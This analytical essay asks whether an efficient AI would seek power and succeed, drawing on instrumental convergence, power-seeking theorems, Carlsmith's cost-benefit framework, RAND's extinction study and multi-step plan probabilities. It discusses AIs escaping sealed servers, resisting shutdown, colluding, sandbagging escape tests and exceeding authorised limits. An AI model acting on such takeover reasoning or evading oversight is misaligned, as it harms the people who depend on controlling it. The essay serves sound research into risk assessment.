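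Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results from computational complexity theory limit practical tasks much less than they seem to, so they don't show that a superintelligence couldn't do much more than people can. The results concern worst cases, exact answers and methods that work on every input. A delivery company needs only a good route through the towns on today's list. Programs have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

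Complexity theory also describes how running time grows with the size of a problem, not how fast a particular machine is. An AI and a person may face the same steep growth, but the AI may still be able to solve much larger problems. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots wouldn't have to solve every NP-hard problem to defeat humanity. Their imperfect shortcuts would only have to be better than ours. Chess and Go support this, since both are very hard in complexity theory's sense and machines beat people at both.

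Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Komodo's 2016 chess rating with Magnus Carlsen's highest and calculates that the program should score 94% against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Similarly, a shipping firm that plans its routes 1–2% better than its rivals may gain a lot in a business where profits are only a few per cent of revenue. As with repeated attempts to escape, though, the advantage adds up only if the agent can keep trying.

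Hardness matters most when an opponent chooses the problem. Someone who encrypts a message, for example, gives eavesdroppers a calculation that is too long to finish. But an eavesdropper may be able to get the message without doing the calculation. Gwern lists methods that America's National Security Agency has used instead, including planting bugs in hardware on its way to customers, exploiting software flaws and obtaining keys through legal orders. An AI could try similar methods if it had the necessary access.

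Gwern is less convincing about an AI that doesn't have access to more computing power. He says that a powerful agent can always use more of it, then considers an AI permanently confined to one computer and asks how intelligent it could be "if it can't get out". He is assuming that enough intelligence would get it out, which is what he needs to show, since a very intelligent AI might still be unable to escape. His essay succeeds as a reply to people who think computational complexity makes AI harmless, but it doesn't show that any particular AI could get the machines it needed.

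### Facts that nobody has recorded

No amount of reasoning will tell you the result of an experiment if your evidence fits several outcomes equally well. You have to run the experiment or find somebody who has.

Yudkowsky thinks that people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from the evidence it already has. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity plays the part of the AI. Flashes in the night sky are messages from beings simulating our universe, whose world runs so slowly compared with ours that people have years to study each message. From very little data, humanity works out how the outside world operates and takes control of it before the simulators understand what is happening. Yudkowsky also claims in the story that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though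 it might still prefer Newton's theory.

That concession matters because the three frames fit Newton's theory, Einstein's theory and countless others that nobody has proposed. Near the Earth's surface, relativistic corrections to gravity are about one part in a billion, so over a five-metre fall they change the apple's position by a few nanometres, which no webcam can detect. A superintelligence might list more candidate theories than any physicist could, but it would need different observations to find out which was true. The story makes this easier than it might be, because the messages happen to contain enough information for humanity to succeed.

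Someone in the pinball discussion made the sceptical case with invented numbers. Suppose that, based on published research, the chance that spinach causes some illness is between 30% and 70%. An AI that read every study and matched grocery receipts to medical records might narrow the range to 56–68%, but it would need new measurements to narrow it further. His opponent answered that nobody knows beforehand where such a limit lies. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, often couldn't tell from a position in a professional game of Go which player would win, but it would have been silly to conclude from this that it couldn't learn to play better than both players.

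Both have a point, but Go is an unusually favourable example because a program can produce as many new games as it needs by playing against itself, and the rules determine who won. Self-play can't show what spinach does to people. To learn that, researchers have to feed people spinach, or at least find out who has been eating it, and then wait for any effects to appear.

Weather forecasting shows that people can badly misjudge how much data a task requires. One estimate held that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models now compete with the best physics-based forecasts after training on about 40 years of data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today, whereas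 a neural network learns a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. The network can also apply what it has learned about storms in one region to another.

More detailed data would not necessarily have helped. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well. A network trained on all the data was about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables, because it also learned how quickly small disturbances spread. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, an existing AI weather model. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that uses one-hour steps.

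The missing detail did little harm to ordinary forecasts, but it caused the networks to misrepresent how errors grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that no network design can make up for information missing from the training data. They suspect that this gap may partly explain why AI models struggle with unprecedented weather extremes. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that existing data are too poor for some purpose or rich enough for every purpose.

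### Waiting for the physical world

An AI can often get missing information by running experiments, but experiments take time. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task would go if the people or machines doing it were smarter. He lists five other factors that the answer depends on: the speed of the outside world (such as how fast cells divide), the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems (including chaotic ones), constraints from people, and the laws of physics.

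He still guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks the other factors would severely limit intelligence at first, but that it would increasingly find ways around them, for instance by designing experiments that reveal more or building better laboratories. So even someone who expects AI to be extremely capable forecasts roughly a tenfold speed-up, which is far from a system getting what it wants as soon as it has thought hard enough.

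Amdahl's law shows how slow steps limit the benefit of fast ones. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that use many processors. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are building and testing. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 0.8. The project still takes 20.8 days, so it is about 4.8 times faster. Even instantaneous thinking would make it only five times faster. But if the system also found a way to halve the building and testing time, the project would take 10.8 days and be more than nine times faster. Once thinking is this fast, the best use for more of it is finding ways to shorten the remaining steps.

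Vaccines are a more extreme case. In the pinball discussion, a commenter who was worried about AI pointed out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but may then take a year or more to test it, make it and get it approved. If the whole process takes a year, designing the vaccine instantly would save about half a per cent of the time. He concluded that intelligence had already done something remarkable in those two days. Much of the year is spent making sure that the vaccine is safe and that regulators agree. An agent that didn't care about safety or approval could skip those steps, so a reckless AI might not have to wait as long as a careful company does.

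Amdahl's law also concerns a single job with fixed steps. A system could still run a thousand projects at once, if it has the equipment, or choose a project that needs less building. An AI that wanted money might write software instead of taking two years to open a factory.

Software should be one of the areas where fast thinking helps most, because producing it requires no physical construction. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported the results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* If 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases, and Amdahl's law fully explained the gap, coding would have been about 36% of the work of producing a release. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build could plausibly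 account for much of the rest.

That calculation is only a rough illustration. The 180% is the top of a range, and some of the extra coding activity may produce code that nobody needs instead of finishing the same work sooner. The numbers also come from tools that left much of the surrounding work to people. A far more capable system might review, test and release software as quickly as it wrote it, which could mostly close the gap between coding and releases. Downloads may be harder to increase. Better AI could make software that more people want, but each new program would still compete for users' limited time and attention.

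### Which limits can a system get around?

Each of the four limits would stop any agent in some cases and only delay it in others. In still other cases, the agent could avoid the limit by choosing a different plan.

| Limit | Stops any agent | Delays an agent | A different plan avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecasting a free pinball through 20 bounces | Forecasts that better instruments would extend | Catching the ball on a flipper |
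| Computation | A program that can tell whether any program will stop | A calculation too big for the available computers | Stealing a key instead of computing it |
| Information | Recovering a record that left no trace | A question that an experiment could settle | A plan that works whatever the answer is |
| Time | Sending a signal faster than light | Building a factory | Renting one |

The impossibilities in the second column offer people little protection, because taking control of the world doesn't obviously require any of them. Delays could matter much more. A system that needs a new factory, a year of experiments or a thousand times more computing power may eventually get what it needs, but until then it depends on what it already has. People might notice what it is doing in the meantime, though the delay helps them only if they can still act.

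A system can switch to a different plan only if its other constraints allow it. The pinball player can catch the ball only because the machine has flippers, and a spy can steal a key only if they can reach the person or computer that holds it. If someone removes those alternatives, a limit that was easy to avoid becomes unavoidable. With only an encrypted message and one computer, even a very clever system may have no better option than guessing the key.

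## Would a system loosen its constraints whatever it wants, and would it succeed?

A system trying to decrypt a message with only one computer could try to get more computers. People who expect catastrophe can answer most arguments about limits in the same way, by pointing out that a system can change its constraints. It can earn money if it is short of it, or look for a way out if it is confined to a server. If the best plan people can think of for a system starts with widening its options, an efficient system will do that or something at least as good.

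C is the chance that the best available plan succeeds. "Get more computers, then break the code" is itself a plan, so if the system could carry it out, C already reflects it. This reply therefore doesn't raise C, but it is a reason to suspect that C is higher than it looks to someone who considers only what the system can do today. How much higher depends on whether systems with very different goals would all try to widen their options, and on how often they would succeed.

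### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction and planning, so a brilliant AI could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a particular island. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it doesn't imply that developers will choose goals at random or find it easy to give an AI the goal they intend.

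Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence. Some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. An AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi doesn't value survival or money for their own sake, but it can't calculate anything once someone switches it off, and money would buy computers to calculate more decimals.

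These tendencies have exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* argues that weak agents have quirks, so they may pursue the same goal in different ways, but the more efficient an agent is, the more safely we can assume that it will use the best means available. Showing that a means would help isn't enough to predict that an agent will use it. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you won't buy it if somebody else is selling one for $400. To predict that a system will seek power, you have to believe that no plan without power-seeking would serve it better.

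Arbital also uses efficiency to set a minimum for what an AI should expect to achieve. If people can see that an "initially unopposed" superintelligence could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading through space and converting all the matter it reaches, then an efficient paperclip maximiser in that position should expect to make at least that many. The reasoning is sound, but H is high only because nobody is resisting, as with Bostrom's "wise singleton".

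### A fork with three destinations

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of instrumental convergence. It represents an environment as a graph of states, with arrows for the moves an agent can make. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

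A cut-down version of their first example shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is off forever. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with two rooms, A and B, and can stay in either forever. Suppose that only the average reward over the very long run matters, so all that counts is where the agent ends up. If just one of the three destinations carries a reward, there are three possibilities:

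| Reward for being off | Reward in room A | Reward in room B | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |

Going right is best in two cases out of three. The same is true of any three different rewards, because the highest is in one of the rooms in four of the six possible arrangements. With 99 rooms on the right, going right would be best 99% of the time. The general proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever going left is better, swapping the reward for being off with the reward in one of the rooms makes going right better, so going right is better in at least as many arrangements as going left.

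Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state as the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off gets 1/2 on average, while an agent in the corridor can get 2/3 on average, because it can choose the higher of two such numbers. Going right therefore gives the agent more power and is also usually optimal.

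They apply the result to the video game *Pac-Man*. If you kept the maze and the ghosts but replaced the scoring with an arbitrary reward function, the best long-run policy would usually still avoid the ghosts, because dying leads only to a single final screen, while surviving keeps thousands of possibilities open. They conclude that, for the same reason, optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

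The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that behaves optimally and can see the state it is in. "Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues stress that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also don't yet know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from others.

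Even within the model, the best route doesn't always go through the most powerful position. In one example, going north gives an agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions. Similarly, you can reach more places from an airport than from the corner shop, but most errands don't take you through an airport.

Their measure can also overstate what a real agent can do. In their lottery example, some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. So they define a second measure, which counts only the plans an agent knows how to find. This one suits efficient systems better, since an efficient system may miss the best plan in its option set.

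### When power-seeking is predictable

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that depended on fewer details of the environment. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he treats power as the range of gambles an agent can choose between, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has goals we know nothing about.

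Tarsney proves that if one option gives such an agent every gamble that another does, plus some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the wider option. If the wider option lets the agent improve on every gamble in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival and free information roughly fit this pattern, because an agent that survives or learns something can usually still do what it would have done otherwise.

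But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options in a way that predicts what an unknown agent will do. In his example, an agent faces a lottery over, say, ten outcomes. It can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 25% and leave the other nine at about 8% each.

An easily pleased agent, which dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest, will choose the first option because it can rule out the bad outcome. Under the second option, that outcome would still have an 8% chance. A demanding agent, which wants one outcome and values the others at nothing, will choose the second option because it gives a 25% chance of that outcome, compared with 11% under the first. We therefore can't predict which option an agent will prefer without knowing its goals.

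This problem mostly disappears if an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because no other option would be better for an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is most predictable in systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much less predictable in a world with many powerful agents, where a bid for power is risky and may require the agent to give up things it values, such as a quiet life. The reply about constraints is therefore less useful than it first appears, because we can predict power-seeking most confidently when we have already assumed that the system is likely to succeed.

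### Useful for most goals, enough for none

Bostrom claims that the convergent means raise the chances of success, which would be true even if they raised them only from 1% to 3%. How much power helps depends on the goal. Money, for example, helps with almost anything a person might want, but rich people still lose elections, get divorced and die of cancer.

An AI with five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee will probably succeed within its existing limits, and it has no time to take over anything. But modest goals are less safe without a deadline. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count indefinitely. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI has a reason to continue as long as getting and using those resources doesn't take away from anything else it wants.

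*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, shows that whether a system would seek power depends heavily on what it must give up to get it. Suppose you want to make one paperclip and spend the next week with your family. Taking over the world would let you check the paperclip endlessly, but you would have to spend a month away from home, hacking computers and building infrastructure. You would probably stay home and accept a slight doubt about the paperclip.

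More resources always help a system with unlimited goals. A paperclip maximiser can use every extra tonne of metal, so it has the most reason to seek power, but it also needs to gain the most to get what it wants. If it failed to get most of the reachable universe, it would miss out on nearly everything it could have had.

Other goals depend on people's willing cooperation. If an AI wants a particular woman to forgive it freely, money and time may help it make amends, but the power to force her is useless. Power may even get in the way, since people are warier of someone who could hurt them. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it, so it could have a reason to bind itself to its promises and let others verify the commitment. An efficient system with a goal like this might tighten some of its own constraints.

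Finally, power is no help with an impossible goal, such as finding the largest prime number.

### When is a bid for power worth the risk?

Even where power would help, trying to get it may not be worth the risk. In his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith criticises his own earlier work for being vague about this part of the argument. He compares the AI's best plan that involves gaining power against people's wishes with its best plan that doesn't. The choice depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI values the power it would get, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be for it, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

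His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name, and if she fails, she may go to prison. Even by her own standards, whether she should try depends on how much she likes her present life and how much she minds lying and stealing.

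If an AI weighs outcomes by their probability, the framework comes down to a single inequality. Let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds, W the value of success after subtracting the costs of getting there, F the value of failure and B the value of the best alternative. The attempt is worthwhile if

pW + (1 − p)F > B

Provided that W is greater than F, this is the same as

p > (B − F) / (W − F)

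Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory and values every paperclip equally. If it stays within its limits, it will make 40 million paperclips before the factory closes. If it seizes the neighbouring factories, it will make 100 million, but if it tries and fails, its owners will switch it off before it has made any. The attempt has a 30% chance of success, so it yields 30 million paperclips on average, and the efficient choice is to stay within its limits. The attempt would break even at a 40% chance of success.

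If the AI has no other options, nobody could improve on its decision, but it has still given up on the 100 million paperclips. People can keep such a system within its limits by making an attempt to loosen them less likely to succeed, or by making the alternative more attractive to it. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI alignment neglect combining limits on what an AI can do with shaping what it wants, although societies prevent most crime this way.

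The same calculation gives an alarming result when the prize is larger. If success would bring ten trillion paperclips, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above four in a million. With a chance of one in 10,000, the AI would try unless it could improve its odds by waiting. So an efficient system may decline a gamble it had a fair chance of winning, or take one it will almost certainly lose. We therefore can't infer much about whether a system would escape its constraints from knowing that it would try.

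One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects such AIs to place almost no value on the best alternative, because their values will hardly overlap with ours. If the value of that alternative (B) is no higher than the value of a failed attempt (F), the AI has nothing to lose, and any chance of success is enough reason to try. This is a serious objection to relying on an AI's caution, but it depends on what future AIs will want, and an AI with alien values can still have something to lose, as the paperclip factory example shows.

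Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoid these calculations by assuming that the AI has a decisive strategic advantage and many easy ways to take over. In that case, the AI would almost certainly succeed, so the consequences of failure hardly matter, and if it objects to one method it can use another. Even a slight preference for having power would be enough to motivate a takeover. He finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI progress were extremely fast.

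### Power that has to be acquired

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans examines where an AI's power would come from. He starts from an economic model of a "jungle", in which stronger agents take what weaker ones have. People are ranked by strength from 0 to 1. If an AI is stronger than all of them and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

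In Gans's model, a new AI starts with no power and has to use resources to become stronger. Reaching strength y takes c(y) in resources and lets the AI take everything that people weaker than y own. It will keep growing stronger only as long as the next person's property is worth more than the extra resources needed to take it.

For example, suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly across the ranking. If reaching strength y uses 100y² units, the AI's net gain is 100y − 100y², which is highest when y is 0.5. The AI takes 50 units from the weaker half of humanity, uses 25 units to gain strength, and leaves the stronger half alone. If reaching strength y uses only 40y² units, the AI's net gain keeps rising until it has taken everything. So the outcome depends on how many resources the AI needs to gain strength, as well as on its goal and its ability to plan. The AI also needs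 a way to start, since it must take enough from the weakest people to build the strength to rob the next weakest.

Gans also argues that a paperclip AI might choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then have the same problem with the specialist that humans have with AI. The specialist would want power, not paperclips, and would soon be strong enough to take the paperclip AI's resources. If the paperclip AI understands this, it won't switch the specialist on. It will get its resources through voluntary trade, and people will be no worse off because it exists.

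Gans recognises that this depends on his assumptions, and that a superintelligent AI might be better than humans at controlling the AIs it builds. He doubts this would solve the problem, because the specialist AI could never be completely sure it had finished its task and might go on accumulating power just in case. He also admits that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals.

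The second concession weakens the argument considerably, because an AI might run more copies of itself, and copies that all want the same paperclips would have little reason to rob each other. It could also gain power by buying, borrowing or persuading, without designing a successor. Gans's argument is therefore a good reason to expect some caution from an AI that can't yet design trustworthy successors, but little reason to expect it from one that can. His point about cost is stronger because it applies to any system that starts with little power.

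### Twenty steps against opposition

A system that decides to seek power may need many steps to go right. Suppose its plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of working. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each step has a 99% chance, that rises to about 82%. A small difference in reliability per step can therefore greatly change the chance of success, which favours the more capable side, but a system that almost never fails at any one step can still fail at the whole plan.

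Second attempts change the result even more. If the system can repeat each failed step once, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, each step's chance of success rises from 95% to 99.75% and the whole plan's from 36% to 95%. This assumes failures have no consequences. If half of them alert people who then shut the system down, the plan's chance is only 59%.

| Plan | Chance that every step works |
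|---|---|
| 20 steps at 95%, no second attempts | 36% |
| 20 steps at 99%, no second attempts | 82% |
| 20 steps at 95%, one second attempt at each | 95% |
| The same, but half of first failures end the plan | 59% |
| 30 steps at 95%, no second attempts | 21% |

These figures hold only if the steps succeed or fail independently. If one mistake, such as misjudging how closely people are watching, would ruin every step, the steps tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a 20-step plan has the same 95% chance of success as a single step. A capable system would also look for a plan with fewer steps, so people can't calculate its chances by inventing a long plan and multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

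People can make an AI system's plans harder to carry out. Each additional safeguard may add a step, and if each step has an independent 95% chance of success, going from 20 steps to 30 would reduce the plan's chance of success from 36% to 21%. People can also learn from a failed attempt. If they fix the weakness the system exploited, a second attempt is less likely to work, and the system gains less from retrying.

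In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a separate disclosure by Anthropic described AI agents that exceeded their authorised limits during tests. These agents were far from cognitively efficient, and people discovered what they had done. So a system can get past a constraint without being efficient, but it may not keep the freedom it gains.

Other AI systems could make success less likely. Carlsmith points out that slightly weaker AIs will already exist when the first superintelligence arrives, and its developers may have used many of them to improve their cybersecurity and test their monitoring. Competing developers will have powerful systems too. He thinks it is unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AIs that were only somewhat better than people. Bostrom likewise warns that the case for unlimited expansion is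 weaker for an agent with rivals of similar power. A latecomer may find nothing left to take if its rivals have already claimed the resources within reach.

Carlsmith worries that AIs guarding one another might join forces against people, or might each stop obeying at the same time. A conspiracy, like a plan with many steps, is less likely to succeed the more parts it has that could fail. If a system needs ten other AIs to keep quiet, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, they all stay quiet only about 35% of the time. They would probably also have to share whatever they won, so each would have less to gain. But if the ten AIs are copies of one model, their decisions won't be independent, and whatever persuades one to keep quiet may persuade them all.

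## What must be added for the step to hold, and does the case for catastrophe need it?

An efficient system's chance of success is at least H, the chance it would have with the best plan humans could find for it, and at most C, the chance it would have with the best plan among its options. The step from efficiency to success therefore holds if H is high, or if C is high and the system's chance is close to C.

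### Two valid arguments

Take a goal that a system either attains or doesn't. The *known-plan argument* is:

1. The system is efficient relative to humanity.
2. People can state a plan that this system could carry out from its actual position, and that would attain its goal with probability p.
3. So the system attains its goal with probability at least p.

The second premise is hard to support mainly because of the words "from its actual position". Supporting it requires finding out which accounts, machines and people the system can reach, who would notice each step, and what they would do about it. A plan for an unopposed AI to fill space with paperclips is easy to describe, but a system on a rented server whose owners read its logs could not use it.

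If people can state a plan, they can also try to block it. For example, if the plan relies on an unguarded administrator account, somebody can close the account, which lowers the plan's chance of success. So p has to be the plan's chance of success after people have responded to it. Otherwise, the argument applies only until they respond.

The *hidden-plan argument* does without a stated plan:

1. Some plan in the system's option set would attain its goal with probability at least q.
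2. The system's own plan falls short of the best one by at most d.
3. So the system attains its goal with probability at least q − d.

If q is 95% and d is ten percentage points, the system succeeds at least 85% of the time. This argument doesn't mention efficiency. Efficiency doesn't imply the second premise either, since the lawyer who missed the precedent from 1911 was efficient relative to her colleagues and the premise is false of her. Efficiency at most makes the second premise more believable, and anyone who can establish both premises doesn't need it.

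| | Known-plan argument | Hidden-plan argument |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true of the system | People can't improve on its choices | Its choices are close to the best possible |
| What must be true of its situation | A plan people can state would probably work | Some plan would probably work, even if nobody can think of it |
| Evidence that would help | Audits of the system's access, and attempts by testers to carry out the plan | Cases where stronger systems succeeded at tasks that people had thought hopeless under the same constraints |

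Even the known-plan argument sets a minimum only for how likely the system is to reach its goal, and leaves open which route it will take. Suppose an AI wants to calculate a trillion new digits of pi by the end of the year, and people can state a plan for seizing the world's data centres that would give it a 60% chance of finishing. If the AI is efficient, its chance of finishing is at least 60%. But it may see that renting the computers would give it a 90% chance, and then it has no reason to seize anything.

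Getting from there to catastrophe requires the further premise that every plan the system would rate at least as highly is also a disaster for people. That is plausible if the goal itself leaves no room for people, as with a paperclip maximiser that would use all the matter within reach. For most other goals, it depends on the incentives that Carlsmith's framework compares. People also gain less from blocking a plan they know about, because the system may have another way to reach its goal.

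### RAND looks for a plan

The 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from the American research organisation RAND, came close to testing the second premise of the known-plan argument. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause that, leaving aside whether it would try.

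They looked at three methods. Nuclear war seemed insufficient to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too dispersed. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

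Engineered pandemics seemed more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

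The third method was to heat the planet. People could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The RAND team called these gases a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear what an AI would contribute. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, such as by aiming nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic.

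In all three scenarios, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an AI without all four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps by accident.

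Only persuasion and concealment on this list depend mainly on thinking well. An AI could be efficient relative to humanity without controlling a single chemical plant, and it could hardly outlive its maintainers before robots could run power stations and replace broken chips. The two-line inference leaves out these constraints. The RAND team's findings are also judgements about what is possible, and Vermeer is sceptical of putting probabilities on extinction, so the findings don't supply a value for p.

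The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that the RAND team chose the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill everyone else as slowly as it liked, if it wanted to. It also wouldn't need robots at the start, since it could steal money from banks and hire people.

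Control is a more relevant goal than extinction, and an AI could cause extinction without starting out with that objective. But the Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam shows only that a country can be made to surrender with few deaths, not that this takes little power, since the bombers belonged to an army that had already invaded. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries kept fighting, so an AI that wanted permanent control would have to leave nobody able to do the same.

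Their other objection is that a future AI has no reason to limit itself to three methods that a RAND team thought of. Some readers answered that the reply should then have described at least one other strategy. With this objection, they move from the known-plan argument to the hidden-plan argument, in which the strategy that matters may be one that nobody can describe.

### Plans that nobody can conceive of

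Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their heads. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she can be confident that it won't tip the board over.

In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if they saw it beforehand. Someone trying to cool a house in the 11th century might understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed him a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it, he couldn't tell that it would work.

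In a small enough domain, such as noughts and crosses, people can contain even a perfect player. Yudkowsky warns that this holds only while the machine is confined to the game. He imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. He also notes that an agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people, if it searches a part of the problem that they find difficult. The program that beat KataGo with the ring attack is an example, since amateurs beat it easily.

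Arbital cautiously concludes that when an AI is strongly uncontainable, people can't readily put a low upper limit on how well it might do. The first premise of the hidden-plan argument is stronger, because it says that C is high. Being unable to set a low limit is a reason not to assume that C is low, but it doesn't show that C is high.

The air conditioner is a persuasive example partly because we already know that air conditioners work. Medieval inventors also drew perpetual motion wheels, and nobody has ever made one work. Someone in the 11th century who dismissed both ideas would have been wrong only about the air conditioner. Even a full explanation of it wouldn't have put it in their option set that summer, because nobody around them could make an electric motor or the current to drive it.

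One sign that a hidden plan exists is that the domain is rich, which in Arbital's sense means that searching with more computing power keeps turning up better solutions. Computer security and human psychology look rich. A problem like opening the ten-digit safe is not rich, because it has one excellent solution and no hints about where to find it. A much better mind may do no better on such a problem than a person.

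Tests can also help, but how much depends on the tester. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a sealed server has a way out they missed. They ask an AI system to escape, and it fails. If the system would have found an existing way out 80% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to about 17%. If it would have found one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. Failed attempts by today's systems are therefore weak evidence about what a much stronger system could do, and weaker still if a system might fail on purpose.

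The engineers learn much more from a success, because it proves that a way out existed. If ever stronger systems kept succeeding, each by a route that people had missed, that would be a reason to expect more successes. Something like this has happened in chess at odds, where people have repeatedly underestimated what a good enough player could do from a bad position.

Odds chess also shows why the second premise of the hidden-plan argument needs its own support. At the deepest search Joshi tried, his new method raised the engine's win rate when playing without a queen by 57 percentage points. So before that method existed, a superhuman chess program's win rate was at least that far below the best achievable, and nobody could have measured the gap. In politics or war, where nobody knows what perfect play would look like, it would be even harder to tell how close a system was to the best possible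 performance.

### How much room is there above people?

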